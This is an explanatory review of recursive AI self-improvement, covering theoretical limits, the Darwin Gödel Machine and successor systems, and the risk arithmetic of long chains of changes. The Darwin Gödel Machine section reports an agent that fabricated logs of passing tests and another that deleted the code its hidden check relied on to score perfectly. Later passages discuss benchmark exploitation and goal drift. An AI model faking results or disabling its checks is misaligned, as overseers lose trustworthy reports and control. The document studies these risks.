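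In 1964 the logician John Myhill turned the idea into a theory of machines that reproduce. He showed that a machine could prove theorems and build a child that proves more, and that this could continue for endless generations. A simple version of the machine has a counter n. It alternates between printing theorems of T*n* and printing a copy of itself with the counter set to n + 1. If T is sound, every generation is sound, but no machine can prove that its child is sound.

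This line grows forever but never reaches every truth, and no cleverer program for choosing axioms could change that. If a program picks one extension after another and never makes a mistake, another program could run the whole line and list every theorem that any generation proves. Those are the theorems of a single consistent theory with checkable axioms, so by Gödel's first theorem there is a true statement that no generation will ever prove. Choosing axioms at random does not help, because the program would have zero chance of settling every arithmetical statement without contradicting itself.

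### Alexander's descending ladder

Against this, Alexander (2020) argues in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* that an idealised machine cannot create a more intelligent one without help. Alexander measures a machine's intelligence by the ordinals it can name.

The construction starts with programs that print other programs. A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and the set of notations is the smallest set that satisfies this rule. Each notation has a level, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the levels of everything it prints. A program that stops without printing anything is therefore a notation at level 0, and a program that prints only that one is at level 1. A program that prints a notation of every finite level, and nothing else, is at level ω.

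An agent is truthful if everything it knows is true. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal above the level of every program that it knows to be a notation. Alexander argues that naming larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise, because each big advance requires more than repeating earlier techniques. No agent can reach every level, because a program that listed all the notations would itself be a notation, and its level would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

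Now suppose a truthful agent X builds a truthful agent Y and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful.

1. From Y's code, X writes a program P that prints every program Y would ever name as a notation.
2. Since X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that P prints only notations.
3. So X knows that P is a notation. P's level equals Y's intelligence, and X's intelligence must be higher than that.

X only has to edit Y's code, not run it, so the result holds even if simulating Y would take far too much computation. It also holds if X picks Y at random from several designs, provided X knows that the chosen one will be truthful. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a line of agents that each know these things about the next must end.

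*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gave the formal version a year earlier, presenting it as evidence that would disprove, or at least severely limit, an intelligence explosion. The argument leaves one exception, which the later paper develops. Two agents could each write part of a child's code and keep that part secret from the other, so that neither knows the whole. The Knight–Darwin law in biology similarly holds that no line of organisms can reproduce forever with only one parent per generation. But if a single agent had made both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still rank below that agent.

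Myhill's machines improve forever and Alexander's decline, but the two results do not conflict. Alexander's theorem applies only when the parent knows that its child is truthful. A parent that adds an axiom to make its child knows the child's code, but does not know that the child is truthful.

The theorem can even show that a child outranks its parent. Suppose the parent writes its own code into the child, together with the axiom "this agent is right about which programs are notations". If the parent is truthful, the axiom is true. The child then knows the parent's code and that the parent is truthful about notations. The proof needs nothing more, so the child ranks higher. The result depends on which agent has this knowledge of the other, regardless of which one built the other.

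Adding only "T is consistent" would not be enough. For the usual theories, adding a true axiom of ordinary arithmetic gives the child new theorems but leaves it at the same level on this ladder.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the parent knows the child is truthful. Alexander reasons that a designer who wants an intelligent child will make sure it believes no mathematical falsehoods, but a designer can succeed at this without being able to know that they have. The assumption even excludes exact copies. An agent that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but William Reinhardt proved that an idealised machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Engineers often know every line of a program without knowing that it will never produce a false statement.

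Like the Löbian obstacle, the result restricts agents that require certainty about their successors. Fallenstein's endless series of sound theories is possible because each theory guarantees the next only under conditions that a program can check at each moment, whereas being a notation is a much more complicated property. Alexander makes a similar point about other endless chains of theories, which work only in weaker languages.

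The ladder also doesn't measure speed. Alexander accepts that a child could rank lower than its parent yet be faster and better at solving practical problems. So a line of agents could become much more useful over many generations even as the range of ordinals they could name shrank.

### How complex later generations can be

Another limit comes from the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

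A program that prints a successor and stops is a description of that successor, so the successor's algorithmic complexity can exceed its maker's by at most a small constant. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* omits this constant when it repeats the claim that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. A program that prints every possible text in turn will eventually print very complex ones, but someone then has to specify which one to keep.

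Over many generations, anyone can describe the nth successor by giving the first program and the number n. Its complexity is therefore at most

complexity of the first program + about log₂ n bits.

Myhill's machines differ only in their counters, so with a standard way of coding numbers, a million generations add about 30 bits of information, roughly as much as four letters of ordinary text. This holds only for a closed system, which receives nothing from outside after it starts.

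The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved a bound of this kind in 2010. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* infers from it that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. However, Mahoney's model measures improvement by a fixed goal, and the score can rise without limit while complexity hardly changes. For example, if the goal is to print as large a number as possible, version n could print n times the number of steps it has been allowed to run. Each version would beat the one before, yet writing version n takes only a short program and the number n.

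Mahoney had earlier posted a self-improving program to a mailing list, in the 2008 thread *A model of RSI*, and called it "rather trivial". A correspondent replied that program and data don't differ substantially, so self-rewriting is only an illusion. This is right in terms of complexity, because one fixed program could do everything that the whole line of versions does. The later versions can still be better, since a fixed program can also become more capable as it runs.

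### Whether complexity measures capability

A popular version of the argument also assumes that a more intelligent program must be more complex. The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects this assumption, arguing that an ideal reasoner may have a short description, while a clumsy one needs a long description that includes all its peculiar mistakes.

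A reader's comment there compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second is simpler and predicts better. The premise would be nearly true if the first AI were already the simplest program that performs as well as it does, but human-written programs are unlikely to be that simple.

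Von Neumann seems to have meant something else when he wrote of machines that build more complicated machines. Zhang and colleagues report that by complication he meant "the potentiality to do things", not how involved the object itself is.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a more precise link between a predictor's complexity and its ability. A predictor sees a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor at each step and printing the opposite of its guess. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more.

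Together with the bound on successors, this limits closed self-improvement. If the first program has a complexity of a million bits, no successor within a million generations can learn every sequence of two million bits.

This limit, too, depends largely on requiring a predictor to learn every sequence. The sequence that defeats a predictor is built using a copy of that predictor, just as the program that defeats a gate contains a copy of the gate. An opponent with the system's code might produce such a sequence, but falling balls and growing cells do not. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that looks for repetition can learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever.

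Legg also shows that the minimum is nearly enough. In principle, a predictor of about a megabyte could learn every sequence that any program of up to a megabyte generates. It would run all those programs side by side, more than 10^2,000,000 of them, and would need a built-in count of how many never stop producing digits, which no general method can calculate. Complexity does not measure how hard such a predictor is to find or run. Legg adds that beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms is also limited by Gödel's incompleteness.

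Computing time makes the same difference to engineered systems. Another comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* compares AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, after one game and after 10^20 games. The source code of the two versions differs only in the roughly four characters that set the number of games, so their complexity is almost identical, but only the version with 10^20 games can play well right now.

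This also answers an informal proof in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that a program cannot build a successor that solves a problem the program itself cannot, because building the successor would be part of the program's own solution. The proof is correct if time is unlimited. But a chess player that needs a billion years for each move and builds one that needs a minute has built a better player.

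Complexity does capture one real limit. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, a machine has to look to find out how it landed, however much it has improved itself. But most AI systems can read, measure and run experiments, and every observation can add information that was not in the first program. Mahoney himself, in the mailing-list message *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, suggested that the smallest such system might need a model of its environment "of unknown complexity".

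### Training on its own output

Language models can write the training data for their own successors, which makes the issue of outside information a practical one. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that writing this data is not self-improvement by itself.

Let Q be the probabilities that the current model gives to different texts, and let R be its successor's. If the successor trains only to predict text drawn from Q, its average loss is

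(a fixed amount that depends on Q) + (the divergence of R from Q).

The divergence is never negative and is zero when R equals Q, so perfect training reproduces the same model. With limited samples, the copy can be worse. In the simplest case, each generation adopts the exact frequencies found in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, an average of about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 generations.

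A little outside data can prevent the drift. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes a share of real data into each update. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the error remains. The sum of the shares has to grow without limit for the error to disappear, but the shares themselves can shrink toward zero.

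A system can also improve on data it generates entirely by itself if something else determines what counts as success. In chess, the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, a proof checker rejects invalid proofs however confident the model is. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-improvement was strongest where a formal verifier supplied the feedback and weakest where a model judged itself.

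Such a checker need not supply new facts about the world. Zenil and colleagues explain the gain with a list of n boxes, one of which holds a prize. The full list determines where the prize is, but someone who has opened only some of the boxes may not know. With 1,024 boxes, the prize's location is worth 10 bits of information, and opening half the boxes yields 5.5 bits on average. Opening more boxes yields the rest without changing the list. Similarly, a theorem prover finds consequences that already followed from its axioms.

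Zenil and colleagues conclude that serious self-improvement needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit programs, equations or other models. A neural network that does this meets their condition, and they say that two frontier AI systems, Fable and Astra, already incorporate such methods. Their argument is therefore against pure self-imitation and leaves recursive self-improvement possible.

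### Adopting axioms without proof

A machine can learn about coins by observation, but it is less clear how it should choose new mathematical axioms. A Gödel machine makes only changes that it can prove useful. Hegelich and colleagues propose that a machine should commit to new axioms without proof, and use its failed proofs to find candidates.

Suppose the machine reasons in PA and wants to know whether a fast routine for Goodstein sequences is correct. Its search might reduce the question to Goodstein's theorem and then get stuck. It would then create two candidate theories, one that adds Goodstein's theorem and one that adds its denial. In general, the machine does the same for any premise b where its search stops:

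- If the old theory could have proved b after a longer search, the candidate with b is merely a shortcut and the other is inconsistent.
- If the old theory could have refuted b, the reverse holds.
- If it could do neither, both candidates are consistent and each settles something new.

The machine cannot tell in advance which case it is in. But if the original question is undecidable in the old theory, at least one of the premises it depends on must be undecidable too. Hegelich and colleagues suggest exploring the candidates in parallel and dropping any that turn out to be inconsistent or useless. Ten independent undecidable premises would give 1,024 consistent combinations.

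This method can generate stronger theories, but checking them for contradictions cannot identify the true one. PA plus the denial of Goodstein's theorem is consistent, so a machine that adopted it would never derive a contradiction. It would still accept the false statement that some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0. If the ten premises are statements of arithmetic, only one of the 1,024 combinations is entirely true.

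The limit on complexity also applies to this proposal. Hegelich and colleagues argue that no architecture with a fixed starting state and fixed rules can generate a history containing irreducible new information, and that connecting finitely many such agents does not change this. If a program picks the branches, its choices add no information that was not already implicit in the program. Coin tosses add information, but they give no reason to think the chosen axioms are true.

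Gödel suggested in 1947 that mathematicians might accept a new axiom because of its consequences, if it settled many questions in ways they could check. A machine could judge candidate axioms the same way. PA proves, for each particular starting number, that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so the machine could collect any number of these proofs. They would all fit Goodstein's theorem, but none would contradict the claim that the sequence from some larger starting number never ends.

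## Systems that improve themselves by testing

A machine that adopts an axiom because its consequences have held up so far is relying on evidence instead of proof. The self-improving programs people have built also rely on evidence. They change their own code, run the new version on some tasks and check its score.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known of these programs in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement to prove that each rewrite is an improvement, because they thought such proofs were impossible to obtain in practice. For example, an extra tool might make a coding program better or worse depending on how its language model behaves, and nobody has axioms that describe that behavior.

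### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The program that improves is a coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Only the Python code changes. The first version was deliberately basic. It could run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files, but it could not edit individual lines.

An archive holds the working versions found so far. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, each round goes like this:

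1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest versions get a further 140.
5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score.

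The choice of parent is random, but each agent has a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

Here s is the share of tasks an agent solves, and c is the number of working children it has. An agent with no children has a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. An agent that solves half the tasks but has nine working children also has a weight of 0.05.

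So the machine keeps any new version that can still edit code, even if it isn't an improvement. A version's score affects how many descendants it is likely to have. In the main run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only measured improvements would have rejected both.

### Scores, comparison runs and cost

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each benchmark and also tried versions with one part changed.

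| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agent could produce nearly two-thirds of the gain on SWE-bench without recursion, by editing other agents while getting no better at editing itself. Letting the improved agents write the edits added another 11 percentage points. The comparison is slightly uneven because the full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the advantage there is probably not due to chance.

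Some of the Polyglot gain was specific to the tasks that guided the search. The score rose by 24 points on those 50 tasks. On the complete benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, which is nearly a third smaller.

The new code also helped some models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues report similar transfer on Polyglot, but the same model's score there rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%, or about three more exercises out of 225.

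The improvements were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view files by line, replace a piece of text without rewriting the file, remember earlier attempts, and try a task several times before choosing the best answer. Some of these changes use more computation, and the better agents were more expensive to run, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation used on each task.

About half of the new versions in the SWE-bench run could no longer edit code, and the system discarded them. This is acceptable for a coding agent in an isolated test environment, but not for a system whose failures would have consequences outside the test.

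### An agent that disabled its own test

The model in these experiments sometimes falsely reported using its tools. In one case it wrote a log of six passing tests without running any. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped develop the system, adds that the agent later read the fake log and treated it as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the machine to correct this behavior. Their code added special markers to every real tool use, and a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score at most 2.

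One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, partly by deleting the imaginary tool use from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it did so by removing the code that produced the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone.

In the ten-task example, where the bounded score rose while the true score fell, the test marked every answer correctly. Here the agent interfered with the marking, and a rule that kept the highest scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated. The researchers caught it by reading the record of code changes. They also found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code, so hiding the code helped but did not prevent the problem.

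### Later systems

SICA, a coding agent from about the same time, also edits its own code, but without the open-ended archive. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results for SICA and several later systems.

An agent that performs well can produce modified versions that perform poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore judges an agent's promise as a parent by the results of all its descendants, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem from that work that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested.

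*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the edits by which agents improve themselves. Earlier systems showed the editing agent one failed attempt at one task. In the new system, the editing agent can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two unrelated agents' attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to tell a real defect from a chance failure.

The Darwin Gödel Machine turned failures into suggestions using a procedure that people had written and that suited only coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system rewrite that procedure too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies self-editing to an agent that does AI research. Its system, AIDE², accepts a rewrite only if it beats every earlier version on data hidden from the agent being rewritten.

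| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Random sample of SWE-bench | 17% | 53% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 60 SWE-bench tasks | not given | 56.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 SWE-bench tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 Polyglot tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Hyperagents | All of Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| AIDE² | Hidden research tasks, graded 0 to 1 | 0.703 | 0.778 |

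The systems used different language models and tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. Liu and colleagues did, however, compare their method with Huxley's using the same model, starting agent and number of test runs. Huxley's method scored 73.3% on SWE-bench, solving three fewer tasks out of 60 than Liu's method, and 77.9% on Polyglot, where the difference was much clearer.

They also tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems. The starting agent solved 16.7% of these and the Mendel agent 26.7%. The Huxley agent had improved on Polyglot but solved only 13.3% of the SWE-bench Pro problems, slightly fewer than the starting agent.

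AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites in eight days. The final version beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years, which scored 0.749 on the same hidden tasks. It also matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks, but on two of them the version from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85. The later rewrites raised the system's score on the hidden tasks and may have reduced its ability on other tasks, though the difference could be noise.

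It is less clear that AIDE² got better at improving itself. The human-built agent wrote all the rewrites in the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the agents AIDE² had discovered, the new agent kept finding improvements, but the researchers could not show that it did the job better than the human-built agent.

*Hyperagents* gives more direct evidence on this point. The starting improver made 50 attempts to produce a program that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and its median gain was zero. Improvers that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots did substantially better at this new task. Part of the difficulty was getting answers into the required format, which the starting program failed to do. The researchers say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

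### Improving the model itself

All these systems leave the language model unchanged and rewrite only the code around it, which Chen and colleagues call the harness. That probably limits how far they can go. The Mendel experiments used a small open model released in 2026, which solved 68.3% of its SWE-bench tasks before any self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, using a model from 2024, needed 80 rounds of self-improvement to reach 50%. Differences in the tasks and the starting code may explain some of the gap, but the newer model seems to have helped at least as much as the 80 rounds of rewriting.

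To improve the model, someone has to train a new one, and AI now does much of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

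Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up by far less than 52 times, but the comparison between models is fair.

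AI can also carry out a whole research project if people set the goal. Anthropic asked how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen both the problem and how to score it.

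Anthropic concludes that AI cannot yet design and build its successor without people, mainly because people still choose what to work on and which results to trust. OpenAI has made the looser claim that present systems show "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Anthropic has acted on the possibility that AI models could speed up their own development. It wrote that recent models could do this in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic had therefore made Fable 5 less effective at helping outsiders build frontier language models, without telling users when this happened. It expected the change to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers objected strongly.

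People play a similar role in published research. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their July 2026 survey concern systems that improve against a fixed standard, with each change scored automatically and people checking the results. Very few concern systems that also rewrite their own standard without human review. The survey can't show how far the companies have gone in private.

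### Judging what counts as better

AI is weaker at judging which changes to keep than at making them. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals.

In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. It preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice. So the models can often improve on a bad decision, but a researcher who always followed their advice would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

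Even an imperfect reviewer can be useful for screening changes. Anthropic has Claude check every change to its code, and found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That makes the checks well worth doing, as long as nobody treats passing them as proof that a change has no bugs.

Judges can also improve if someone already has answers to train them on. *Hyperagents* evolved a program that was 71% accurate at predicting which papers a conference would accept, compared with 63% for an earlier program written by people. But the evolved program was learning to match the reviewers, including any mistakes they made. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score, while keeping the objective fixed within each stage. This may make the test harder to exploit, but the system then needs a way to tell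 whether a new evaluator is better than the old one.

A self-improving system also needs a test that its agents won't cheat on. If it tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it can make a rare fault common. Suppose each of 100 candidates independently has a 1% chance of cheating its way to a perfect score. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%, and that candidate will probably be selected.

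However, self-improvement doesn't have to make cheating worse. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents exploited flaws in programming tasks that were not used in the selection. The rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. They suggest that hidden grading removed much of the reward for tricks that worked only on the visible score. A 32% rate is still too high to leave an agent unsupervised with its own test.

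AI agents have done much better at research when people can measure the goal well. In Anthropic's project on weak supervision, the agents could test each idea and see whether it raised their score. A researcher choosing what to work on next has no such score to guide the choice.

### What machine-found proofs can show

Proof is the most reliable test available, because a simple program can check a finished proof no matter who or what found it. Proofs found by machines also help us judge whether incompleteness is what limits machine reasoning in practice.

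If a machine proves a statement that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and a computer can check the proof, then the statement was provable from the checker's axioms all along. Mathematicians had failed because the problem was hard, not because it was undecidable.

No list of such proofs could contradict Gödel's theorem, though, because the theorem implies that some statements have no proof, and those would never appear on the list. When a machine searches for a proof and fails, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the statement is undecidable or merely harder to prove. Mathematicians also tend to work on problems they expect to have a proof, so their problems are a favourable sample.

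Nor do checked proofs remove the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an agent must approve its successor before there are any proofs to check.

A checker also doesn't test whether a formal statement expresses what people care about. In the project on trust between logical inductors, Lean accepted formal statements that were much weaker than the claims in English. A gap between a formal definition of a "safe successor" and what people want from one could be much harder to notice.

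A proof can also set a limit on every program that does a given task. For example, any method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n² steps, because the answer has n² entries to write down. Such proofs are compatible with Rice's theorem, which only rules out a procedure that correctly sorts all programs by some property of what they compute. A single proof can still cover infinitely many programs.

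Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so this limit also restricts one kind of self-improvement. No successor, however intelligent, will find a method that needs fewer steps than this limit allows. The limit is unrelated to undecidability and probably matters little in practice, since a great deal of improvement is still possible through better chips, better code and networks that need fewer multiplications.

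## Whether missing guarantees would stop an intelligence explosion

Programs that improve themselves by testing changes have run for up to about a hundred rounds with no guarantee that the changes are safe. An intelligence explosion might take many more rounds, and a tiny risk in each round can add up to a large one over thousands. Even if the theorems don't prevent a machine from building better successors, a long series of successors might still eventually fail without such guarantees.

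As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. An intelligence explosion takes a large number of self-changes.
2. No system can certify all of them.
3. Some uncertified changes do serious damage.
4. The damage accumulates from one generation to the next.
5. So a self-improving system breaks down before it gets far beyond human intelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy argued in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that bugs might accumulate the way mutations do in living things. A bug that does not hurt performance is hard to notice, so later versions inherit it. Enough of these bugs could cause wrong results, bad judgements about which new version is better, or a complete breakdown.

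### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose each change has a chance r of ruining the system, so that it can neither improve further nor recover. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n changes is (1 − r)^n. Nobody has measured r for a real system, so the value of 0.1% used here is only an illustration.

| Number of changes | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
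| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | less than 1 in 10^400,000 |

The result is very different if the risk shrinks with each change. Suppose the nth change has a risk of 1% divided by 2^n, which is 0.5% for the first change, 0.25% for the second, and so on. These risks add up to 1%, so the chance of surviving forever is above 99%. With a constant risk, r would have to be about one in 100 billion to give a 99% chance of surviving even a billion changes.

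If the risk shrinks more slowly, as 1% divided by n, ruin is certain eventually, because the risks add up without limit. But the system still has about an 81% chance of surviving a billion changes, so the eventual ruin would hardly matter to an intelligence explosion.

Testing probably could not halve the risk with every change. If the only evidence is a series of trials without a failure, it takes about 3/r trials to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below r. Under the halving schedule, the tenth change would need about 300,000 trials and the thirtieth about 320 billion. The statistical gates of Wu and colleagues need far less data because they measure a change's average effect, but a rare disaster barely affects an average. To reduce its risk this fast, a system would have to reason about its changes as well as test them.

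### How many changes an explosion needs

If about a hundred sizable steps are enough for an intelligence explosion, as Chalmers suggested, a system with a 0.1% risk of failure at each step has about a 90% chance of completing them. Training a neural network changes its settings billions of times, but engineers can test the finished network before they retire the old one, so the whole training run counts as one step in this calculation.

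The process also doesn't need a single program that keeps rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and data centres can form the feedback loop together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, jointly design the next generation. They could try a million designs and discard nearly all of them. A bad design would waste some time and computing power but would not damage the designers.

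The claim that no system can certify all its changes is also uncertain. Moser and colleagues proved that no gate recognises every possible improvement, but this does not show that a system needs the improvements its gate misses. Still, as with the Gödel machine, it is hard to prove that changes to what a system has learned are useful. It is therefore reasonable to grant that a system improving quickly would make many changes it could not certify, and that some would be harmful.

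Whether the harm builds up depends on repair as well as damage. Life on Earth has survived harmful mutations because natural selection removes many of the worst ones. A self-improving system uses tests to catch bugs, and a more capable successor may also find bugs that its predecessor missed. If each generation adds 10 hidden bugs and removes a fifth of those it inherited, the number levels off at 50. Yampolskiy's worry is most serious for bugs in the part of the system that evaluates new versions, since these bugs could weaken the repair process.

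### Backups, rollback and competing copies

A backup lets a system undo many changes that would otherwise ruin it. If the system can detect and undo 99% of them, the risk per change falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 changes rises from 37% to 99%. The chance of surviving 100,000 changes is 37%.

Something other than the damaged version has to decide when to use the backup, because a system whose judgement has gone wrong may not revert itself. Restoring old code also does not undo what the system did in the meantime, such as deleting data or sending copies of itself elsewhere.

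Running competing copies reduces the risk even more. Suppose ten separate lines each make 1,000 changes, and each change has a 0.1% chance of ruining its line. The chance that at least one line survives is about 99%, and the operators can restart the failed lines from a survivor. This assumes that the lines fail independently, but they may share their original code, training data and tests, and one flaw in a shared test could ruin all ten.

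The chance that none of the ten lines goes wrong is about 0.005%. Growth can continue if even one line survives. But if a line can go wrong by pursuing a harmful goal instead of by breaking down, a single such line may be enough to cause a disaster. In that case, running more copies makes both continued growth and disaster more likely.

### Whether so many changes would need formal proof

Some researchers who study the Löbian obstacle have defended the need for proof with a thought experiment. Suppose a person whose brain is emulated in detail on a computer wants to become superintelligent without losing their values. They make billions of mostly small changes to their own code, judging each by careful but fallible human reasoning. The researchers expected that the person would either end up with very different values (or stop functioning), or realise how much confidence each change required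 and make far fewer. The researchers knew of no way except formal proof to gain enough confidence in most of the changes.

The survival calculation partly supports them, because nobody can keep the risk of a mistake as low as one in 100 billion by informal reasoning.

Critics familiar with program verification replied that a self-improving system can choose changes that are easy to check. For example, a checker can sort all the states a program might be in into a finite number of groups, then list every move between groups that might be possible. If no series of listed moves leads to a bad state, the program cannot reach one. This check always finishes, and engineers have used such methods on fairly complex software. The check will reject some safe programs, because the list can include moves that the program never makes, but the critics did not consider that a serious restriction.

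The defenders of proof accepted that a system can often prove a particular change safe. They worried about a long chain of successors, in which the first AI cannot examine the millionth and so runs into the Löbian obstacle. The critics wanted a concrete example of a realistic system that would face this obstacle. The defenders could offer only simplified logical models, and pointed out that nobody could yet write down any general AI.

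Both sides had a point, but we can learn little from the thought experiment about whether an explosion would stop, because it concerns a person who insists on keeping their values. Someone who didn't insist on this could accept any change that made them more capable. Even a careful person could combine the billions of changes into a hundred versions and test each one before replacing the previous one. If each version carried a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of getting through all hundred would be about 99%.

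Another proposal is to keep a trusted top level fixed and let everything below it change. The fixed part might be the learning algorithm or the component that approves new versions. The designers would have to justify their trust in it only once, and the system could still become very powerful. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* raises the question of whether a system's goals and its verification module must stay unchanged, like the stretches of DNA that related species share.

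A fixed learning algorithm does not determine what the system learns, though. Training could produce a part that pursues its own aims and plans for self-improvement. A proof that the system eventually settles on good behaviour would not rule this out if settling took longer than anyone planned to run the system. Yampolskiy expects that as a system becomes more rational, it will tend to remove the constraints its programmers gave it. To prevent that, something outside the program would have to protect the fixed part.

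### Gaining power while losing the original goals

Suppose an AI that manages a hospital modifies itself in a way that makes it a much better planner but also makes it care about recorded health scores instead of patients' health. Better planning helps with the new goal as much as the old one, so the AI has as much reason as before to keep improving, and its capability keeps growing even though its makers have lost what they wanted.

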